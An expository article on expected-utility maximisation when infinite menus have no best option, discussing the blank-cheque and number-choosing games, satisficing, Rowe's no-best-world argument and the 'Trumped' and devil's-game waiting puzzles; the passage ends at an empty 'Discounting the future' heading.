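# Infinitely many decisions and no maximum utility: how expected-utility maximisation fares when no plan is best

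## What it means for a choice to have no best option

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the acts open to her. Most of it uses a single rule, expected-utility maximisation, under which she should choose an option with the greatest expected utility. The rule presupposes that such an option exists. A finite set of options always contains one, but an infinite set may not, and since the 1980s philosophers have devised a number of puzzles from this possibility. In many of them, an agent faces infinitely many decisions, takes what looks like the better act at each one, and ends up worse off than if she had turned everything down.

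The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the vocabulary with an umbrella. An act is something the agent can do (take the umbrella, leave it at home). A state is a way the world might be that she doesn't control (rain, no rain). Act and state together produce an outcome, and utility is a number that measures how much she prefers that outcome to others. Suppose rain has probability 0.6. With the umbrella she stays dry but encumbered in either state, which has utility 5. Without it she gets 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. To find an act's expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add:

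EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the two acts had tied, either would have been acceptable.

Many problems involve more than one decision. In these problems, the same rule applies to plans instead of single acts. A plan specifies what the agent does at every decision she will face. Below, an option is an act or a plan, and a menu is the set of available options.

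If every option on a finite menu has a finite expected utility, at least one option must be best. An agent can find one by comparing the first two options, keeping the better one, comparing that with the third, and so on through the list. The option left at the end is at least as good as every other, which is how *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) defines "best". It also cites a more general result by the economist Amartya Sen, that a finite menu has a best option if the ranking is complete, meaning that any two options compare, and acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict improvements leads back to where it began. A ranking by ordinary numbers meets both conditions. So when every option has a finite expected utility and none is best, the menu must be infinite, and incomparable values and circular preferences are not the explanation.

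Standard treatments rule out choices with no best option at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) lists three usual assumptions: finitely many acts, finitely many states, and finite utilities. Each can be dropped without the others. Allowing infinitely many states gives the St Petersburg game, a single gamble with finite prizes and an infinite expected utility. Allowing infinitely many acts can by itself leave an agent with no best option, even when the agent knows exactly what every act will bring.

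### Maximum, supremum and bound

People confuse upper bounds, suprema and maxima here. An upper bound is any number that no available utility exceeds; if 3 is one, so are 4 and 100. The supremum is the smallest upper bound. The maximum is the utility of a best available option, so a supremum that no option reaches is not a maximum.

| Utilities on the menu | Bounded? | Supremum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
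| 1, 2, 3 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | yes | 1 | none |
| 1, 2, 3, … | no (unbounded above) | no finite one | none |
| 0, −1, −2, … | no (unbounded below) | 0 | 0 |

Utility is bounded when it always stays between two fixed finite numbers. This is neither necessary nor sufficient for a menu to have a best option. The second menu is bounded but has no maximum, because the nth option is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so each option halves the remaining distance to 1 and none reaches it. The last menu is unbounded but has a maximum, the option worth 0. An infinite menu can have a best option, as the second menu would if it also included an option worth exactly 1.

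The second and third menus both lack a maximum, but the second has a finite supremum, and the agent can get as close to it as she likes. If she is content to fall short by one part in a thousand, the tenth option will do, because 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1024. An option within a chosen small distance of a finite supremum is near-best. The third menu has no finite supremum, so none of its options is near-best. The philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, illustrate this with a God who lets you live any finite number of years you name. If your utility rises with the length of your life but stays under a ceiling, "pick a large number" is vague but useful advice. If it rises in proportion to the years, a number is large only relative to a threshold that you made up.

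Whether utilities are bounded or unbounded makes little difference to choices without risk. The formula 1 − 1/2ᵘ turns the utilities 1, 2, 3, … into 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … and keeps them in the same order, so an agent choosing among sure things has the same ranking on both scales, with no best option on either. The difference matters when there is risk. Suppose she can have either the first option for sure or a coin toss between the third option and nothing (utility 0). On the unbounded scale, the toss has an expected utility of 1.5, which is more than the sure option's 1, but on the bounded scale it has 7/16, which is less than 1/2. Because a rescaling can change preferences between gambles in this way, decision theorists usually allow only those that multiply every utility by a positive constant and add another constant. No such rescaling can make a bounded scale unbounded or create a maximum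 where there was none.

### Where infinitely many decisions come from

Peter Vallentyne's *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives about the simplest case possible. Time comes in discrete steps, with a first step and no last. At step n the agent can either produce n units of value, which ends the game, or postpone, in which case she chooses at the next step between n + 1 units and postponing again. These values already include any discounting for delay. She never has more than two options at a time, but a plan settles what she does at every step, and its result depends on when, if ever, it has her stop. There are therefore infinitely many plans with different results. With a deadline at step 100, the best plan is to wait until then and collect 100 units. Without a deadline, no plan is best, because every plan that stops is worse than one that stops a step later,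 and the plan that never stops produces nothing.

When no decision closes off the later ones, the number of plans grows much faster. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. Infinitely many allow more plans than there are whole numbers, because any numbered list of plans leaves at least one out. A missing plan can be built by differing from the first plan at the first decision, from the second plan at the second decision, and so on.

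Infinitely many decisions do not strictly require endless time. They could form a supertask, which consists of infinitely many acts completed in a finite time; the philosopher J. F. Thomson coined the word in 1954. If the first decision takes half an hour, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, the whole series takes one hour. Some philosophers have objected that nobody can complete a task without a last step, and this series has no last decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) reports the standard reply, which is that "complete" can mean either performing a final act or performing every act. The agent never performs a final act, but by the end of the hour she has performed every act on the list. The two meanings coincide only in finite tasks. A supertask is also more convenient for decision puzzles than endless time, because somebody can look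 at the whole pattern of decisions afterwards and reward the agent accordingly.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne distinguish two versions of their puzzles. In one, the agent chooses a whole infinite pattern of acceptances and refusals at once. In the other, she decides piece by piece, choosing only the next act each time. Unless she can bind herself (make a plan that her later self cannot revise), she may not carry out the plan she originally settled on. Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, a later version of Vallentyne's entry, draw a similar distinction between one choice from infinitely many options and an infinite sequence of choices from finitely many options each.

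### Improving a plan one decision at a time

One act dominates another when it is better whatever else the agent chooses and however the world turns out. Neither taking nor leaving the umbrella dominates, since leaving it is better in the dry and worse in the rain. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case where one option does dominate. You are dressing for a party with finitely many outfits to choose from, and your green pants go better than any other pair with every possible combination of shoes, socks and the rest. You must wear the green pants, because at least one of the finitely many outfits has maximal utility, and it can't be one without the green pants, since swapping them in would improve it.

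Only the first of those steps uses finiteness. When there is no best outfit, the second step still shows that every outfit without the green pants could be better, but this is now true of every outfit, with or without them. Arntzenius and colleagues built their best-known puzzle, Satan's Apple, on this failure.

Step-by-step choice is a related procedure in which an agent takes the better act at each decision while holding all the other decisions fixed. It can fail even in small finite problems when no act dominates. Suppose formal shoes with formal trousers are worth 10, casual shoes with casual trousers 6, and any mixture 0. Someone dressed casually who reconsiders one item at a time will never change, because either single change takes her from 6 to 0. When every category has a dominant item, she cannot get stuck this way. Each swap to a dominant item is an improvement, and after finitely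 many swaps she is wearing the best outfit.

With infinitely many decisions, the swaps never end. If Vallentyne's agent starts with the plan "stop whenever you can", she gets 1 unit. If her first decision changes to "postpone" and her later ones stay fixed, she stops at step 2 and gets 2. If the second changes too, she gets 3. Each change improves the plan, but if she makes all of them she gets nothing. Postponing isn't dominant here, because stopping now is better if she is going to postpone for ever after. No finite number of changes produces "always postpone", so the fact that each change is an improvement doesn't determine the utility of that plan.

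Bartha, Barker and Hájek's *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) introduced the term "discontinuity at infinity" for cases where the utility of an infinite plan differs from the limit of the utilities of the finite plans that approach it. In Vallentyne's case, the finite plans have utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and the infinite plan has utility 0. The discontinuity can also occur when utility is bounded. If stopping at step n had utility 1 − 1/2ⁿ instead, the utilities of the finite plans would approach 1, and the infinite plan would still have utility 0.

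Quantities other than utility can jump in the same way. In one example, someone drops balls 1 to 10 into a jar and takes out ball 1, then drops in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and so on, speeding up so that infinitely many steps are finished in a finite time (a supertask). The jar holds 9 balls after the first step, then 18, then 27. On the usual answer, it is empty at the end, because every ball is taken out at some step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer assumes that balls move continuously and don't jump back into the jar at the last moment.

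Many infinite plans involve no jump. An agent who can pick up 1/2 a unit at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on does best by picking up everything. The finite plans approach a value of 1, the infinite plan is worth exactly 1, and taking the better act at every step leads her to the maximum. Step-by-step choice can therefore work over infinitely many steps, but it doesn't always. Barrett and Arntzenius (1999), in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, describe an agent who takes the greatest profit on each of infinitely many transactions and ends up worse off than one who takes the least.

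### Infinitely many chances

Some of the puzzles involve chance. Analysing these relies mainly on the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two facts about infinite sequences of trials. Both lemmas use the sum of the trials' chances of success.

If the trials' chances of success add up to a finite number, then with probability one only finitely many trials succeed. This is because the sum is the average number of successes, which would be infinite if there were any positive probability of infinitely many. For example, chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so with probability one the successes eventually stop.

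If the chances of success have an infinite sum and the trials are independent, then with probability one infinitely many trials succeed. At any point in the series, the probability that every later trial fails is the product (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″)…, where p, p′, p″, … are the later chances of success. When those chances have an infinite sum, the product is zero, so with probability one there is another success. The chances may shrink towards zero, provided they shrink slowly enough. For example, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … has an infinite sum, while 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … has a finite one. Without independence, the result can fail. If a single coin toss decides all the trials together, each has a 1/2 chance of success and the sum is infinite, yet half the time there are no successes.

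"With probability one" is slightly weaker than "necessarily". A fair coin could land heads for ever; the probability of it is zero.

Even a tiny constant chance of accepting each offer defeats a plan to refuse forever. Arntzenius and colleagues, crediting Jamie Dreier, consider an agent who refuses now and expects to go on refusing, except that she has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later offer. With probability one, she accepts infinitely many offers. For her to accept only finitely many, her chance of accepting must fall fast enough that the sum of those chances over all the offers is finite.

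### Three candidate diagnoses

An agent's losses in these puzzles have three obvious possible causes. One is the number of decisions. Arntzenius and colleagues attribute the losses to this, arguing that infinitely many deals can be bad as a package even when each is favourable, and that an agent who decides on them one at a time and cannot bind herself to a plan may be unable to avoid the bad package. If this is the only cause, an agent who makes just one decision should not face such losses.

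Unbounded utility is another possible source of the trouble. The standard way to block several of the puzzles is to require that rational agents have bounded utilities. Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not impose this restriction, because some apparently coherent preferences need an unbounded scale. The test is to rescale the payoffs so that they all stay below a fixed limit and see whether the trouble remains.

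The last possible cause is the lack of a maximum. If every plan open to an agent is worse than another, she cannot pick a best one, however many decisions she faces and whatever her utility scale. If this is the cause, an agent who does have a best plan should be safe, even with infinitely many decisions to make.

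## Naming any number: a single choice with no best option

On AskPhilosophers (2008), a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, a reader described an aunt with an infinite bank balance who sends her niece a signed cheque for her birthday with the amount left blank. The niece may fill in any finite sum, and every extra dollar is worth at least something to her. Any sum she writes looks like a mistake because a larger one would be better, but leaving the cheque unused on her dresser looks like a worse mistake.

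*The Number Choosing Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous casebash (2016), describes a game without the bank. You name a finite number x, receive x units of utility, and the game ends. The lifespans God offers in Arntzenius and colleagues' example work the same way, with years in place of dollars. Casebash compensates the player for any effort, so a human player's need to stop naming digits before collecting anything does not produce a best answer.

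The player makes one decision and faces no risk, so a menu can lack a maximum without infinitely many decisions. It can also lack one when utility is bounded. In another version of casebash's game, you may name any number below 100, so 99.9 is better than 99, and 99.99 is better than 99.9. The cheque's utility may also be bounded. Allen Stairs, who answered the reader on AskPhilosophers, points out that every extra dollar can add utility while the total stays under a ceiling.

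Of the three candidate causes of the agent's losses, only the lack of a maximum is common to both versions of the game, yet the player doesn't lose in either. Whatever positive number she names, she is better off than if she had refused to play. She gets nothing only if she holds out for a number she could not have improved on. So the lack of a maximum is not enough to ruin an agent, although it makes it hard to say what she should do.

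### Incomparable options

An agent can also lack a best option because the options are incomparable. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in medicine and a career in music, and neither is better than the other, nor are they equally good. Neither career is best, but both are unbeaten, meaning that no available option is better. Amartya Sen proposes that the agent should choose any unbeaten option. (He calls such options "maximal", which is easy to confuse with "maximum".) *Optimization and Beyond* argues that Sen's proposal is not a justified basis for choosing between incomparable options, but it does at least give the agent something to choose.

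Expected-utility maximisation gives the niece no sum to choose, since for every sum she could write on her cheque, another is better. She already knows which of any two sums is better, so thinking more carefully about her values won't help her, though it might help the person choosing a career.

The two difficulties can also occur together. The aunt might offer a choice between a blank cheque for money and a blank cheque for extra years of life. Even if no sum of money were comparable with any number of years, every option would still be worse than another on the same cheque.

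### Whether every answer is irrational

According to casebash, nobody can be perfectly rational in the number game if a rational agent is one who maximises utility. Someone who names 2 is more rational than someone who names 1, someone who names 3 is more rational still, and so on without end. Roy Sorensen, as reported in Tucker's *How to think about satisficing* (2016), takes the harsher view that the lack of a best option guarantees that your choice is irrational. The niece would then be in a dilemma, where every option is wrong, including not choosing.

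Several commenters on casebash's post blamed the definition. One, dxu, compared a utility maximiser in a world with no maximum utility to an unstoppable force in a world with an immovable object. dxu argued that the two descriptions can't both hold, and that we learn nothing about rationality from this. Another, Vaniver, compared the problem to linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest value of a quantity under a set of constraints. One ordinary result of that method is "unbounded", and when you get it, you record that the problem has no solution and move on. A third commenter, Silver_Swift, objected that the player still has to name a number.

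Stairs locates the gap in the argument more exactly. Whatever the niece writes, it would have been rational to ask for more, but it does not follow that she was irrational not to. That conclusion requires a further principle, that it is irrational to choose any option when a better one is available.

Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, gives an argument that can fill this gap, using two principles that look weaker. The first, which he calls No Worst, forbids an agent to choose an option that is worse than every other option on the menu. Under the second, which is due to Sen, an option that is acceptable on a menu remains acceptable when some of the other options are removed. Rubio's example is that if LeBron is one of the best basketball players in the world, he is one of the best in the United States.

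Together, No Worst and Sen's condition leave the niece with no acceptable sum for the cheque. On a shorter menu containing only a million dollars and every larger sum, a million is the worst option, so No Worst forbids it. If a million were acceptable on the full cheque, Sen's condition would make it acceptable on the shorter menu too. It is therefore not acceptable on the full cheque, and the same reasoning applies to every other sum.

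The argument is valid, but the two principles are weak only when taken separately. If one option beats another on any menu, finite or infinite, No Worst forbids the worse one when the menu is cut down to those two. By Sen's condition, the worse option was then also unacceptable on the original menu. Together, the principles therefore forbid every beatable option, so anyone who doubts this ban has reason to doubt one of them.

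Sen's condition seems the easier one to give up here. If the niece can write only a million or two million, writing a million is a mistake because she could have had the best option. That objection doesn't apply to writing a million on the blank cheque, where no sum is best. Removing the other sums creates a best option, and it is not surprising that this changes what she may choose. The dilemma view is consistent, but it has little to recommend it once we drop the assumption that rational choosers must always choose a best option. It also doesn't distinguish between writing one dollar and writing a billion, so the niece would need a further principle to conclude that a billion is the better choice.

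### Settling for enough

Michael Slote, in his lectures *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, rejects the view that rationality requires you to do the best you can for yourself. An agent who takes an option because it is good enough is "satisficing". The economist Herbert Simon used the word for a rule of thumb that saves people with limited reasoning powers from considering everything. Slote makes the stronger claim that satisficing can be rational even when you know that something better is available. His examples include people who turn down a snack they would enjoy or accept less than the highest price for their house. If he is right, the niece can rationally write down enough to live on very comfortably and stop there.

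But the usual reasons for satisficing do not apply to her. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is nutritious and reasonably tasty, while an optimiser keeps walking until she reaches the end of the line or runs out of time. Satisficing can be sensible because searching uses time and attention that the agent needs for other goals. When the options are already laid out and ranked, Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of taking a worse one. The niece is in this position, and she loses nothing by naming a longer number.

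Schmidtz also observes that when circumstances don't determine a best option, people often add constraints of their own until there is one. For example, someone looking for a house might give herself a month to find one. The niece could restrict herself to nine-digit whole-dollar amounts and write $999,999,999, the best choice under that restriction. But the house-hunter sets a deadline because she has other things to do with her life, whereas the niece has no comparable reason to stop at nine digits, and ten would serve her better.

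Tucker argues that people who defend a large but beatable choice are mostly defending what he calls "motivated submaximization", not satisficing. A motivated submaximizer aims at the best but takes less because of some other consideration, which here is the lack of a best option. A satisficer, in his sense, aims only at enough, and could turn down the best option even where there was one. He imagines a genie who offers you any degree of well-being you like, with no highest degree. Someone who wants as much as possible might name some very high degree because there is no highest, and would still care about getting more. Tucker reports that many philosophers, including Slote and Schmidtz, find it obvious that you may rationally accept the genie's offer at some arbitrarily high level. This seems the more natural defence of the niece, since she would like more money.

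Even if satisficing is sometimes rational, it needs a threshold, and Rubio shows how a fixed threshold can fail. Suppose the threshold is $77, and the agent must do the best she can when no option reaches it. She receives a blank cheque on an account that holds exactly $77, at a bank that deals in arbitrarily small fractions of a cent and refuses any cheque that would empty the account. She can have any sum below $77, but none reaches the threshold and none is the best she can do, so the rule gives her no guidance. The same problem arises for any other threshold, because the account can hold exactly that amount.

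### Coming close to a finite supremum

Rubio's cheque is an easy case in practice. Anyone would write $76.99 or something like it, with good reason, since no other option is better by as much as a cent. The same reasoning applies to every menu with a finite supremum. For any positive tolerance, however small, some option is within that tolerance of the supremum. Otherwise the supremum minus the tolerance would be a smaller upper bound, and the supremum is by definition the smallest. An agent who takes such an option could have done better, but she knows in advance that she is giving up less than the tolerance. She chooses the tolerance, and the choice matters less the smaller she makes it.

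When utility is unbounded, this advice has no content. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility to the niece, then for any sum she writes and any shortfall you name, some other sum would have been better by more than that shortfall. This is as true of a trillion dollars as of one dollar. Nor can the shortfall be measured as a percentage, because there is no finite total to take a percentage of.

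Gambles make the difference easier to see. Someone who has written $76.99 on Rubio's cheque should refuse to exchange it for a 99 per cent chance of any other sum on the menu and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, because the gamble's expected value is below 0.99 × $77, or $76.23. But if the niece has written a billion dollars on her aunt's cheque and is offered instead a one-in-a-billion chance of any larger sum she names, with nothing otherwise, she should accept. She should name a sum above 10¹⁸ dollars, since a billionth of that is more than a billion. However much she has written and however small the chance, she could name a sum large enough to make the gamble better than keeping the cheque.

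### Ranking the choices without a verdict

Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that in the unbounded case we rank the choices instead of asking which one is rational. Someone who asks God for one year of life acts better than someone who asks for none, and someone who asks for two years acts better again. The LessWrong commenter gjm similarly suggested that in the number game one course of action can be more rational than another even when none is most rational. In reply, casebash accepted the comparison but still thought it reasonable to reserve "perfect rationality" for being more rational than any other agent, which leaves a disagreement largely about terminology.

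Ranking the options is the least committal answer, because the rival views accept the ranking too. Defenders of the dilemma view and satisficers can both agree that naming a billion is better than naming one. But the ranking always places a higher number above any number the player considers, so a player who waits until no better option remains will never act.

Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that it is puzzling what would cause someone to ask for one lifespan instead of another. They compare the puzzle to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real ass goes to one of them and doesn't starve. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the ass has no reason to prefer the other bale, whereas the player always has a reason to prefer a larger number. Still, she has a much stronger reason to name some positive number than to name none, and she can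 act on it only by naming a number she could have improved on.

### Leaving the number to chance

If every number is too small, perhaps the niece should not choose a number herself. She could toss a fair coin until it lands tails, count the tosses, and write 2ᵏ dollars if there were k of them. She writes $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. These are the chances and prizes of a St Petersburg game, and the expected value is

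(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. In expectation, this lottery is better than any sum she could write directly, so it looks like the best option that the cheque seemed to lack.

But she could use the same coin and write twice as much, $4 after one toss, $8 after two, and so on. This doubled lottery pays more however the coin lands, so it dominates the original. Doubling the prizes again produces a lottery that dominates that one. All these lotteries have infinite expected value, so comparing their expected values doesn't rank them. Allowing lotteries therefore gives the niece a new series of ever better options with no best one.

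Other lotteries do no better. The niece can beat any lottery with a finite expected value by writing a larger sum for certain. In the game where every number must be below 100, any lottery over the permitted numbers has an expected value below 100, and some permitted number is larger than that value.

Carrying out the plan is also a problem. With the original lottery, she writes $512 or less 511 times out of 512. Suppose the coin gives $8. She can still write $9 instead, which is better. Unless she can bind herself to accept the result, she faces the same choice as before.

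### A creator who could always have made a better world

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a version of the cheque problem in which God chooses a world to create. Suppose that God can create any of infinitely many worlds and that, as Aquinas thought, for each of them there is a better one. Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, argues that no all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being could then create a world at all. He relies on Principle B, the claim that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, some possible being is morally better than that creator. Since no being could be morally better than God, God cannot have created a world when he could have created a better one.

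Under Principle B, a chooser falls short if a better option was available, though the choice need not be wrong. Rowe allows that creating the best world might go beyond a creator's duty, in which case a creator who did less would break no obligation but would still fall short of perfection.

Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994), in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, reply with a story about a good, all-powerful and all-knowing creator named Jove. He sets aside the worlds that fail some basic standard, such as those containing lives not worth living. He numbers the others 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the least good upwards, and builds a device to pick a number at random, which gives him 777. Another creator, Juno, uses an identical device and gets 999. Her world is better than his, but only by luck, and luck does not make her a better person. A third creator, Thor, rejects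 world 777 only because 888 is better. If he consistently rejected every world that had a better alternative, he would reject 888 and all the worlds after it too, and would create nothing, which is far worse than what Jove did.

The device cannot give every world an equal chance. In standard probability theory, infinitely many equal positive chances would add up to more than 1, and infinitely many zero chances would add up to 0. So the device must favour some worlds over others, and a second device that added 1 to each of its results would dominate it. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder concede that there may be no best device, and at the end they drop the device, saying that it would not have reflected badly on Jove either if he had simply picked world 777. Their case rests on the claim that no rival creator's way of choosing shows greater goodness.

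Rowe thinks Thor does. His Thor has higher standards than Jove and won't settle for any of worlds 1 to 800 while he can create a better one. Rowe compares this to his own rule of never buying Jonathan apples when the tastier Gala apples are available, although he would take Jonathans over no apples. In *The Real Problem of No Best World* (1996), Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder had already asked why Thor draws the line where he does. If his reason is that the worlds above the line are better than those below it, the same reason counts against every line, and he will never create. If he has no reason, his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's. He might have a more substantial principle, such as allowing no pointless suffering, but they see no reason to believe in an endless series of such principles, each more demanding than the last. Rowe answers that no such series is necessary. Every creator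 can follow the same principle of never creating a world less good than he judges acceptable when he can create a better one, and better creators will judge fewer worlds acceptable.

This answer moves the arbitrariness into the judgement about what is acceptable. Rowe has a reason to draw his line between Jonathans and Galas, because Galas taste much better, and he can stop there if the shop has nothing better still. There is no comparable reason to draw a line between world 800 and world 801. Thor's policy guarantees a better result than the worst that Jove's might produce, so in one sense it is the better policy. It is much less clear that it makes Thor a better person, since he has no more reason for his line than Jove has for a lower one.

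In *Improvable Creations*, van Inwagen (2024) attacks Principle B with a human example. The Devil raises the probability that Susan's son will come to a bad end by an enormous factor, then lets her name any finite number and divides the probability by it. Whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better for her son. Van Inwagen thinks it obvious that this does not stop Susan from being a perfect mother. Whether she is one depends on what she is like, not on whether there is a largest number.

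The example is persuasive, but Susan has an advantage that the creator lacks. A probability is never more than 1, so if she names n, her son's risk is at most 1/n. She can make the danger negligible by naming a number with a hundred digits, and nobody could then accuse her of neglecting him. She therefore has near-best options, unlike the niece or a creator whose possible worlds improve without limit. Her case shows that choosing an option when a better one is available need not be a fault, but it doesn't show that this is equally innocent when there is no limit to how much is given up. Nor are all her answers equally good, since we would wonder how much she cared about her son if she had said "two".

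The dispute remains open. Kraay (2005) examined three published replies to Rowe and found none of them decisive, but also found that Rowe's argument needed more defence than he had given it. Rowe acknowledges that he is far from proving Principle B, as *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) notes. *Why an unsurpassable being cannot create a surpassable world* (2005) raises several problems for the opposing claim that Jove is unsurpassable. Interpretations of Jove's defenders also differ. In *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, Kraay (2021) says that he had read some prominent replies as appeals to divine satisficing, while Tucker reads them as appeals to motivated submaximization.

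Rubio's own conclusion is more radical than any of these. He holds that a theist should accept that no norms of morality or rationality restrict which world God creates, so God may create even arbitrarily bad worlds. His argument raises a problem for Jove's initial sorting. On the traditional view that Rubio considers, God necessarily exists and is necessarily good, so a world that God may not create is not possible, and creating it is not an option. Once Jove has ruled out the worlds that fail his standard, world 1 is the worst one left. No Worst forbids creating it, so it is eliminated too, and world 2 becomes the worst. The same reasoning eliminates every world on the list. Rubio avoids this result by denying that God had any grounds for ruling out the first worlds.

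The niece does not face this collapse. Under No Worst, she ought not to write the smallest sum on the menu, but she still can, so it stays on the menu and the next sum up never becomes the worst.

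## A day in Hell for two in Heaven: when waiting always pays

The niece with the blank cheque can name any sum at once, and any sum makes her richer. If she had to wait for the larger sums, she could wait for ever and get nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues describe such a case, in which the waiting itself is torture.

The puzzle "Trumped" begins with a fictional Donald Trump arriving in Purgatory. God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory for good. If he refuses, he stays in Purgatory for ever. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. The next evening, as he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven in return for one more day in Hell, which he must serve first. Donald accepts for the same reason. God repeats the offer every evening and Donald always accepts,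 so he spends eternity in Hell.

A day in Hell is worth −1, a day in Purgatory 0 and a day in Heaven +1. If Donald leaves after n days in Hell, he gets 2n days in Heaven, so the plan is worth −n + 2n = n. Leaving after ten days is worth 10, and leaving after eleven is worth 11. No plan is best, because leaving a day later always adds 1. Never leaving is the worst plan, because its total, −1 − 1 − 1 − …, falls below every finite number. Donald ends up following that plan if he stays another day every evening because it looks like the better deal.

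Arntzenius and colleagues point out that the story omits things Donald would need to know, such as whether God will make another offer after a refusal. The simplest assumption is that the first refusal ends the offers and that Donald knows this from the start. His plans then differ only in when he leaves, if he ever does. This gives the puzzle the same form as Vallentyne's game of producing value or postponing, except that waiting is painful. Vallentyne's agent gets nothing if she postpones for ever, but if Donald never leaves, he ends up far worse off than if he had turned down the first deal.

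According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald's mistake is to ignore which offers he will accept later. Each evening he compares leaving now with leaving tomorrow, but he won't leave tomorrow. If he will accept every later offer, accepting tonight's means staying in Hell for ever, so he should leave at once.

Correcting this mistake still doesn't tell him when to leave. Suppose he can predict what he would do on every later evening but cannot bind himself. Staying tonight is right if he would leave on some later evening, since he would then collect more. Leaving tonight is right only if he would never leave later. So leaving on the tenth evening, for example, is right only if he would stay on the eleventh and every evening after that. But then staying on the eleventh would be a mistake, because it would keep him in Hell for ever. The same argument rules out leaving on any other evening,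 and staying every evening is a mistake from the start. So no pattern of choices makes every choice right given the later ones.

### Wine, a charitable trust and the devil's lottery

Arntzenius and colleagues adapted "Trumped" from a 1997 puzzle by Arntzenius and David McCarthy. The earliest related puzzle they mention is from 1983, by the philosopher John Pollock. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, a page on a website of curiosities, reproduces Pollock's puzzle. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. When should we drink a bottle of it? Any day we choose is too early, but if we never open the bottle, nobody benefits. The puzzle involves no torment and no chance. It doesn't need unbounded utility either, since the wine could keep improving while its quality stayed below a fixed limit.

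Arntzenius and colleagues recommend a 1995 puzzle by Landesman as a realistic variant. You put money into a charitable trust, and when the trust ends, the money goes to an organisation that fights famine and poverty. The fund grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, so the longer you wait, the more misery it can relieve, but if the trust never ends, it relieves none. A real trustee has reasons to pay out that the puzzle leaves aside. Markets can crash, for instance, and some people who are hungry now will die before a later payment.

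Edward Gracely's version, published in 1988, adds chance. In Futility Closet's retelling, *The Devil’s Game* (2012), Ms C is in Hell, and the devil will let her play one game for her release. If she plays today, her chance of winning is 1/2. Tomorrow it will be 2/3, the day after 3/4, and so on. If she wins she goes to Heaven, and if she loses she stays in Hell for ever. After a year her chance is about 0.997, and one more day raises it by only about 0.000007. But the joy of Heaven is infinite, and 0.000007 times infinity is still infinite, while another day in Hell adds only a finite amount of torment. Waiting therefore always seems worthwhile, though Gracely asked why she should "stay forever in a place in order to increase her chances of leaving it".

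Waiting is always better here because the stakes are infinite. Suppose instead that winning is worth a million units more than losing, and that Ms C loses one unit for each day she waits. Waiting from day n to day n + 1 raises her chance of winning by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so it is worthwhile only while (n + 1)(n + 2) is below a million. She should play on day 999. Finite stakes give her a best day because each extra day adds less to her chance than the one before. Donald would still have no best day, because he gains a full unit from every extra day and the difference between any two of his departure dates is already finite.

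*Deciding and time* (2014) applies Arntzenius and colleagues' analysis to Gracely's puzzle and argues that Bayesian decision theory can handle it. The paper also considers a subject who doesn't know that her choices will never end. She is harder to criticise than Donald, because nobody can blame her for overlooking future offers she has no reason to expect. The paper still argues that her paradox, too, is only apparent.

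### A ceiling on utility

Donald's plans are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, but an example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Trust in Bayes* (2008) suggests that unbounded utility isn't the cause of his trouble. Yudkowsky was replying to the philosopher Vann McGee, who had argued that rational agents must have bounded utilities. In Yudkowsky's example, someone offers you $0.50 today, or $0.75 if you wait until tomorrow. Tomorrow he offers to replace the $0.75 with $0.875 the day after, and so on. The dollars stand for units of utility, and your utility can never exceed 1.

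Collecting on day n yields 1 − 1/2ⁿ and never collecting yields nothing, as in the bounded version of Vallentyne's game. Choosing the better deal each day leads to the worst result, as it does for Donald.

The bound does make the problem milder, because you have near-best plans and Donald has none. Your gains from waiting also shrink, so a little tolerance is enough to stop you. If you ignore any improvement smaller than a thousandth, you will stop on day 9 with about 0.998. A similar rule doesn't help Donald, because each extra day gives him exactly one more unit, and any fixed tolerance either stops him before he starts or never stops him. But if you insist on every improvement, however small, you will still wait forever, despite the bound.

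Yudkowsky's explanation is the discontinuity at infinity, though he doesn't use the term. Waiting as long as possible is best under any deadline, but that doesn't make waiting for ever a good plan when there is no deadline. For a version in which the dollars rise from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on, he says you can't maximise and should just pick a number.

### Discounting the future

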